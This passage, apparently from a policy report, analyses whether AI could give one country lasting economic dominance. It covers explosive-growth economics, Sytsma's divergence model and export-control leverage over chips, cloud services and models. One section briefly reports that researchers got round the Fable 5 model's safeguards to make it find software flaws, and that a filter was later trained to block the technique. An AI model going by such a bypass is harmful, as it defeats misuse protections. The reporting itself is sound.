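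The argument based on government power does not apply to an alliance of states, and shared ideology may bind its members only weakly. A reader of Forethought's newsletter urged caution about contrasting the United States with authoritarian countries, given the Trump administration's conduct. By Davidson's figures, the United States would produce almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output, so once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, its other members would have good reason to fear that the United States would outgrow them next.

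### American factories on foreign soil

If American companies used AI to build robots in Germany, statisticians would count the output as German. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed over whether it would still add to American power. Davidson pointed out that the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo compared the investment to the mines, factories and railways that Europeans built in Africa, India and the Americas, which did not stop Europe from becoming dominant. He accepted that host governments could collect a substantial part of the profits if the leader let them, but thought the money would be of little use if the leader refused to sell them its best AI.

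They also disagreed about firms that the leader could not easily replace. Davidson thought ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or hire its suppliers. Davidson expected starting again with the suppliers to take many months, which might use up the lead.

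The colonial comparison involves political control as well as ownership, since European governments ruled much of the land on which those mines and railways stood. An American company in Germany would depend on German courts and police. But while the oil-producing states learned to run the oil business themselves, the host might never learn to run the new factories. If nobody outside the leading country understood how they worked, the host could tax or close them but might not be able to operate them. Foreign production would then give the leader structural power without adding to its share of world output.

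Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also objected that a country could outgrow the world without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times that of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. One reply was that a large enough technological lead would eventually overcome those weapons.

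Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, since it could refuse deals that helped its rivals more easily than a country could. It would need more physical capital than everyone else, who have about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, but would still bet against the company.

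### Resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow all others combined by claiming nearly all of the sun's energy, even if growth did not keep accelerating. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output enormously, if it had enough raw materials.

The argument has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, countries claim space resources in proportion to their output, so a country with 60% of output takes 60% of the solar system. Its share stays at 60%, but its lead becomes permanent. On Earth, the leader would eventually run out of new technologies to discover and the others would catch up, but in space they would find the resources already taken. In the stronger form, the first country to arrive takes almost everything, and a country with 60% of output might end up with over 90% of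 the resources.

Davidson doesn't settle which is more likely. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they saw that the leader was going to outgrow them, though the leader might promise to respect their sovereignty. The accounting is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters, some respondents said it was unclear whether output in space would count towards American GDP.

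### Why economists doubt explosive growth

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth greatly, as Davidson acknowledges. One reason is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long, even though a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back everything else.

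Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose AI can do certain tasks in unlimited quantity, and these tasks account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the remaining tasks set a ceiling on output. Cognitive work that a computer could do makes up about a third of the American economy. The table applies the formula to a country that starts with 25% of world output and is the only one to have such AI.

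| σ | Output multiplied by | Leader's new share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 53% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and cite a related estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. At those values, even unlimited artificial thinking would leave the leader far short of absolute preponderance. At 0.75, the leader would produce more than half of world output even without robots. These estimates come from economies in which people still do most of the thinking, so they may be a poor guide to an economy full of AI.

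In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads to more tasks and to research itself, and growth accelerates slowly. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. The results are preliminary, and the measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. If that measure is halved, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

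Economists disagree about which tasks would be automated last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points to physical work, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to human checking of AI's work. If either task always requires people, growth will eventually slow again however good the AI is.

Others expect the weak links to disappear sooner. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years, because better technology in one field helped research in others and higher output paid for more research. Bottlenecks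 did not prevent this if automation advanced fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once the last weak links are gone, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon that will happen, if it ever does.

The 69 economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ended in February 2026, gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The forecast seems low, since such robots would remove most of the physical weak links. But even if the United States grew by 7% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, it would need about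 29 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

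## A model of when a temporary lead becomes permanent

A country could also pull away without starting out larger, if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) modeled mathematically when this would happen. Under Sytsma's definition, a state has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its early lead and the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma adapted the term from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it describes only a gap in resources and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone. The two sides in Sytsma's model can start level, whereas Davidson's leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

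### Two blocs and the gaps between them

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, either of which could be a single country. Each makes one kind of good using capital, human workers and AI workers, and the AI can do any job a person can. Sytsma tracks five gaps between the blocs. X is the gap in technology quality, which raises the output of all labour, human or artificial. Z is the gap in deployment, the amount of AI labour used per person. H is the gap in the hardware that runs AI, K the gap in other capital per person, and Y the gap in income per person. Each gap is a difference between logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 a hundred times as much.

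Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

dX/dt = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
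| β | How much using AI more widely improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

In the first equation, companies learn only from AI that they run, so technology improves with the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. In the second, better AI gains more users, but if a leader tries to deploy more than its hardware lead allows, its deployment lead shrinks at a rate set by τ. In the third, the richer bloc can afford more chips and data centres.

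The income gap is Y = αK + (1 − α)(X + Z), where α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. Sytsma ran the model with two speeds of investment. If capital adjusts fast, the richer bloc immediately builds the extra factories and equipment its technology can use, and Y equals X + Z. If capital adjusts slowly, K moves toward Y each year by 7 to 12% of the difference between them.

Sytsma based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There was no evidence to use for β and ρ, so Sytsma tried every value from 0 to 1.

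### Three routes to divergence

Once the head starts have faded (φ, ξ and ψ fall to zero), the remaining gaps either shrink towards zero or grow without limit. The most direct way for them to grow is self-improving technology. If λx is above 0, a bloc with better AI uses it to develop the next generation faster, and the technology gap grows in proportion to its size. Nothing else in the first equation reduces the gap, so a positive λx is enough to make it grow without limit.

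The gaps can also grow when λx is negative and technology leaks steadily to the follower. In the deployment loop, wider use of AI generates data and experience that improve it, and better AI is then used more widely. Suppose there is plenty of hardware and the deployment gap has reached the level at which it neither grows nor shrinks. Then ρX + λzZ = 0, so Z = −ρX/λz. Putting this into the first equation gives

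dX/dt = (λx − βρ/λz)·X

Since λz is negative, the second term in the brackets adds to growth. The technology gap widens when βρ > λxλz, meaning that learning and adoption reinforce each other faster than imitation and market saturation reduce the lead.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it has chips to run, so H takes the place of Z. The loop then passes through income: a richer bloc buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and becomes richer still. With fast capital, Y = X + H, and the hardware gap stops changing when H = −μX/(λh + μ). The first equation becomes

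dX/dt = (λx − βμ/(λh + μ))·X

The sum λh + μ is negative across Sytsma's ranges, so this gap widens when βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). Slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but does not change either threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20% a year if left alone (λx = λz = −0.2). If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, above the threshold of 0.04, and the two gaps grow together at a rate of −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below the threshold, and the gaps shrink at a rate of 0.1 a year. In the table, capital is fast and the leader starts 10% richer, with that lead split equally between technology and deployment.

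| Year | Leader's income relative to the follower's, strong loop | The same, weak loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 576 | 1.05 |

The strong loop takes off so suddenly because the gaps are logarithms that double about once a year, and each doubling squares the underlying ratio. By year 10 the leader would have about 10⁴⁵ times the follower's income, which is impossible, so these equations, like Davidson's, can describe only the early part of a divergence. Sytsma accepts that if imitation grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would eventually settle at a very large but finite size.

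The loop would also run out of hardware long before then, because the leader's hardware gap would have to double every year to keep up. In Sytsma's own version of this scenario, the hardware gap closes at 20% a year and μ is at its maximum of 0.1. If hardware is the limit, the gaps still grow, but at a rate of only 0.15, so a 10% lead in income would take about 25 years, instead of five and a half, to become a hundredfold lead.

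That maximum is comparable to a wartime mobilisation, because Sytsma scaled μ so that its range corresponds to a country spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. In this example the hardware loop needs a μ of at least 0.036, which corresponds to 3.6% of GDP. Furman put the American data-centre boom at 1.3% of GDP. The comparison is loose, because μ measures how hardware responds to a lead in income and not how much a country spends, but it suggests that this loop would need considerably more investment than the present boom.

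A lead can also last a long time without being self-reinforcing. In a scenario Sytsma calls the stable gap, all three gaps close at 15% a year by themselves, while β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. These gaps would grow if hardware were unlimited, but when it is scarce they shrink, taking about 32 years to halve. Such a leader would eventually lose its position, as Britain did, but could still have relative preponderance for a generation.

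### The simulations

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The largest head start let the leader build a sevenfold advantage in each of technology, deployment and hardware before it began to fade. Sytsma recorded whether the gaps closed or grew, and whether the leader had a hundred times the follower's income per person by year 20.

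| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start. The head start sets how wide the gaps are when feedback takes over, but whether they then grow depends on the other values. A longer head start or faster investment made a growing gap more likely to reach a hundredfold within 20 years.

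Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment loop for two, because growing deployment nearly always ran into a shortage of hardware. In a newsletter article also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

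### What the follower could do

Sytsma next tested two packages of policies that the follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to supplies for building more data centres, which lowers λx, λh, β and μ and raises τ. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, government purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers, which lowers ρ, λz and β. The table covers only runs that would have reached a hundredfold gap without these policies. The delays are averages for the runs that still reached that gap with the policies in place.

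| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-improving technology | Delay in years | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 0.4 | 30% | 2.6 |
| Medium denial | 6% | 0.9 | 68% | 4.9 |
| Strong denial | 12% | 1.3 | 93% | 6.9 |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 0 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 0 | 15% | 0.8 |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 | 19% | 1.3 |

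Denial worked far better where the leader's growth depended on hardware and income, because it weakened several parts of that loop at once. It did little against self-improving technology, but this result depends largely on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Even strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, so it could make λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, and the simulations used values of up to 0.50. Neither package includes a follower stealing the leader's best model, which would immediately close part of the technology gap.

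The standard for success is also lenient. Strong denial kept the gap below fiftyfold in 86% of the runs without self-improving technology, but a follower with a fortieth of the leader's income would meet that standard and would hardly have restored the balance.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In runs with self-improving technology, strong denial avoided the hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, compared with 12% if it waited for a fivefold gap. The other runs support the conclusion less strongly, because strong denial worked almost as well when the follower acted a little later, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

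Both packages look more like what the United States now does to China than like anything China could easily do in return. A Chinese policy of denial would work only if American AI companies depended on something China controls, such as minerals used in chipmaking.

### How much depends on self-improving technology

The simulations cannot give the probability that a lead will become permanent, because their results depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. So λx was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, and in those runs the gaps were bound to grow whatever the other values were. About 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest.

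Readers who think self-improving technology is more or less likely than Sytsma's range implies can use these two figures to recalculate the overall share. If the technology had a 10% chance, about 13% of runs would reach a hundredfold gap. At 20% the share would be 20%, and at 50% it would be 42%. These shares still rely on Sytsma's ranges for everything else.

The upper limit for λx also depends on several assumptions. Sytsma started from an estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) that progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If AI took over the research, that progress might become three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumed a fourfold speedup for the leader alone, which adds 3 × 1.4 to the leader's rate. Sytsma also assumed that half of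 software progress affects the quality of technology in the economy and that a quarter of the gain does not reach the follower. This gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50.

The calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap would widen each year if only the leader had automated research. That amount is a steady addition, like φ, but the calculation appears to treat it as λx, which multiplies the existing gap. At λx = 0.5, the gap would widen by about 65% more each year than the year before. A steady addition of 0.53 a year would still produce a hundredfold gap in technology in about nine years, provided the follower had no automated research in all that time. Chinese companies have usually matched American models within months. If the follower automated its research six months after the leader, the addition would stop after giving the leader an advantage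 of about 30%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) offers a way to test whether λx is positive, by asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or compute. If it would, a more advanced bloc would progress faster than a less advanced one, and the gap between them would tend to grow. λx would be positive only if this effect outweighed imitation.

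Their calculation follows one turn of the loop. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to yield about 1% more efficiency. That 1% adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least another 1%, or about 15% per point.

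Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be even lower. On this evidence λx is negative for now, but they also find that the effect of each point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

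The 15% threshold doesn't account for the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and so makes acceleration possible with a smaller effect on research. The explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues simulated depended partly on the same feedback, but it is still weak across the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies pay for most of their expansion with investors' money, so a country with deep capital markets can build up a hardware lead before AI has made it any richer. Sytsma's third equation doesn't allow for this because it has hardware follow income.

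Self-improvement might also be temporary or narrow. AI might speed up some parts of research, but progress would return to its old pace once the parts AI can't do became the bottleneck. Sytsma instead keeps λx constant for 20 years. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much better at most paid work. But Sytsma's model has a single measure of technology quality, so whatever speeds up research also makes the whole economy more productive.

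### What the gaps would mean for a country's share

Sytsma applies the term decisive economic advantage to every run in which the gaps grew, but many of those gaps stayed small. About 28% of all runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and in those runs the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Japan and South Korea closed much wider gaps in the twentieth century, so meeting the mathematical test for divergence doesn't show that the follower in these runs had lost the ability to catch up. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that passed it, so few runs ended just short of a hundredfold gap.

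The model's gaps are in income per person and are not adjusted for population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were a hundred times China's, total American output would be about 25 times China's. If American income per person were only 1.3 times China's, total American output would be about a third of China's. By the figures Ding uses, American income per person is already about six times China's, beyond the fivefold gap at which the follower in Sytsma's model begins to act. Sytsma assumes that any lead in income comes from AI and starts from zero, so the results fit two countries that start with equal incomes better than they fit the United States and China.

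Population also affects the feedback. A country pays for data centres out of its total income and learns from all of its users, so a large follower could keep up more easily than the model implies.

A hundredfold gap is also far more than absolute preponderance requires. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's income has to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's. The United States would go from a quarter of world output to half in the same time if it grew 5.6% a year faster than the rest of the world. But the simulations would test for absolute preponderance only if the following bloc included every other country, and Sytsma did not calibrate the model for that case.

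### If AI cannot replace all labour

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so that a country can always produce more by adding AI. An appendix relaxes this by supposing that people and AI are imperfect substitutes. If n is the amount of AI labour per human worker, adjusted for productivity, effective labour per worker becomes

(1 + n^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ measures how easily AI can replace people. The table shows how much effective labour rises when a country uses 1% more AI.

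| AI labour relative to human labour | Perfect substitutes | σ = 2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 times as much | 0.9% | 0.75% | 0.1% |
| 99 times as much | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.01% |

Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change the speed and size of a divergence but need not prevent one. The formula supports this if σ is above 1, because AI becomes nearly as valuable as under perfect substitution once a country has enough of it. Sytsma does not discuss values below 1, at which each addition of AI is worth less than the last and the limited number of people caps effective labour. A leader with unlimited AI would then gain little over a follower that already had a good deal of it.

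Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is in this range, but it applies only while there are essential tasks that AI can't do. If AI could do every task, Sytsma's original assumption would be reasonable.

In Sytsma's model, even a low σ would not stop a divergence driven by self-improving technology, because technology quality also multiplies the output of human workers without limit. That is a strong assumption for people whose work AI can't do. A nurse with better software can see more patients, but probably not a hundred times as many.

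### What else the model leaves out

Sytsma lists many of the model's limits. It does not forecast when AGI will arrive or who will build it. It assumes that AI systems work reliably and do what their operators want, that progress is smooth, without sudden breakthroughs, and that the strength of each kind of feedback never changes. It also ignores political resistance and the cost of retraining displaced workers, either of which could slow a leader that deployed AI quickly. Sytsma says the results show how competition might work under idealised conditions, and that a different response could reverse even a decisive lead.

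The leader and follower also barely trade in the model. It represents imitation only in the rates at which the gaps close, and neither side gains from buying the other's products. In reality, a follower could rent the leader's AI to raise its own output, which would narrow the income gap. It might then have less reason to develop its own AI, as Sytsma points out, and the technology gap could widen at the same time.

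The model has only two blocs, and *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the newsletter article, acknowledges that this leaves out third countries and alliances. Several followers could share research and the cost of data centres, which would let them build more hardware. The leader might also depend on third countries, as the United States does for advanced chips, whereas in the model a richer bloc can always turn its money into more hardware.

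## How control of chips, cloud services and models gives power over other states

A country can gain power from AI without growing faster than others if they cannot do without what it supplies. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments exploit this kind of dependence. It builds on Strange's idea of structural power and adds an account of where such power comes from and when it fails.

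Farrell and Newman describe the world economy as a set of networks linking banks, companies and computers. New members tend to connect to whichever members already have the most links, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them. A few hubs therefore end up handling most of the traffic. Companies create hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain was once the hub of world trade, finance and insurance, so its military planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

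The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States and its European allies could monitor users of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, and cut them off, as long as the allies agreed. On the internet, American agencies could obtain foreigners' data from American companies but could not legally make those companies cut other countries off. Monitoring or cutting off users in these ways is impossible in a market without a hub, such as oil, which too many countries sell for there to be a single point of control.

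AI services can produce both effects. A company that hosts a model can record what its customers ask it to do. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts at misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American law lets the government demand records about foreigners from technology companies. Farrell and Newman's evidence concerns older internet and telephone services, but a foreign ministry or laboratory that rents an American model exposes its work in much the same way, unlike a buyer of American machine tools.

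### The links of the supply chain

The table shows who controls each part of the AI supply chain. The replacement times are rough judgements, since nobody has yet had to replace most of these suppliers.

| Link | Main controller | Effect of a cut-off | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, Google, Amazon) | Installed chips keep working, but the buyer can't add more | Years. Huawei produces about 4% as much compute as Nvidia |
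| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Existing machines run until they need parts | Many years. No other company makes them |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan (TSMC) | Supplies of new chips dry up within months | Years. The United States may have 28% of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Chip companies can't finish new AI chips | Years, though Chinese production is growing |
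| Chipmaking chemicals | Japan | Factories stop when their stocks run out | Probably years |
| Cloud services | United States (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | The service stops at once | Months if another provider has room, years to build data centres |
| Frontier models | United States, with China second | Hosted models stop at once, downloaded ones keep working | Days for a weaker model, and 4 to 8 months for an equal one in mid-2026 |
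| Rare earths and some other minerals | China | Factories stop when their stocks run out | Years, to open mines and refineries |

A cut-off takes effect fastest when customers rent the service. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud market, and a decision in Washington could stop their services within hours. A ban on chip sales does no immediate harm to a country that already has chips, but it is much harder to escape. The United States therefore has quick leverage through models and cloud services, and slower, more durable leverage through chip design.

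The United States does not control the links in the chip supply chain that would take longest to replace. Nvidia could not make new chips without Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines, Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, and a war over Taiwan could stop production for everyone. When the Biden administration tightened its controls on sales to China, it had to negotiate parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands, according to the newsletter AI Central. American power over chips, like American power over SWIFT, depends on allies agreeing to use it.

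These allies have rarely used their positions against the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* attributes Europe's weak bargaining power partly to its lack of a common semiconductor policy. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold machines, it would also risk losing the chips, cloud services and military protection it gets from the United States.

### How the United States uses its position

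In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports seven original signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands and the European Union joined in June, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Together these economies control every link in the table except minerals.

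But the declaration is not binding. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the group but notes complaints that it is unfocused, centres on the United States and lacks Canada and Mexico. Its budget is also small. In July the State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs, starting in Panama. If other members adopted the system, it could also help the United States see who ships what to whom.

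In November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the signatories, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. The United States has been more successful at setting the agenda, which Strange would have recognised as structural power. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as favouring growth over strict regulation of AI.

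The Trump administration also promotes the export of complete American AI systems, sold as packages of chips, cloud services and models. A country that trains its engineers and builds its public services around such a package would find it expensive to switch. American companies would get the revenue, and the American government would gain authority over more of the hubs.

Conditions on chip sales can have a similar effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most countries faced limits, and China and other rivals were largely excluded. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that the rule put western Europe in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the middle one. The Trump administration withdrew the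 rule in May 2025. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced that month and advanced in March 2026, would put tracking technology in exported chips, extending the panopticon effect from online services to hardware.

### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to named AI models that were already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

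On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

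The order made no demands of any foreign government, so it is weak evidence of how well threatening a cut-off would work. According to AI Frontiers, the administration may have wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and used export controls because they were available. But the order did show that the government now has a legal means of cutting foreigners off from an online service, which Farrell and Newman found it lacked in 2019.

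It also exposed two weaknesses. First, the government could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, although companies could solve that problem by verifying who their customers are. Second, other models had the same ability. When Anthropic tested older models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several found them, including China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

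The order hurt the American export programme. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that officials had shown the programme's strategy no longer mattered to them (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that other countries now know they can lose American models at any time, for reasons nobody has to disclose. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

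In response, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed at that month's G7 summit that "trusted partners" get privileged access to the latest models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a system in which different countries get stronger or weaker versions of the same model. This would be more practical leverage than a complete ban, because the government could adjust a country's access in small steps and American companies would keep most of their sales.

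### China's minerals and models

China has used its strongest chokepoint in a similar way. On 9 October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* explains that the rules also covered goods that foreign factories made with Chinese technology or with more than a specified amount of Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied the same principle to foreign goods made with American technology.

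According to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the announcement came ten days after the United States extended its trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. China had obtained relief from the American rule before most of its own controls took effect. The newsletter Sinocism's *PRC expands export controls* judged that China had the upper hand in rare earths, but that the United States had leverage elsewhere that it had been unwilling to use.

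Open-weight models give China a different kind of influence, because the Chinese government can neither monitor nor switch off a model once a company has published it. The models also earn little. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says that profits in China's AI industry are weak because the strategy relies on future revenue. But CSIS notes that low prices help Chinese companies enter developing economies and may secure later customers there. Open models also weaken American leverage by giving every customer an alternative to American models.

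China may stop giving away its best models. In mid-2026 its commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models at home. On 16 October the ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according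 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

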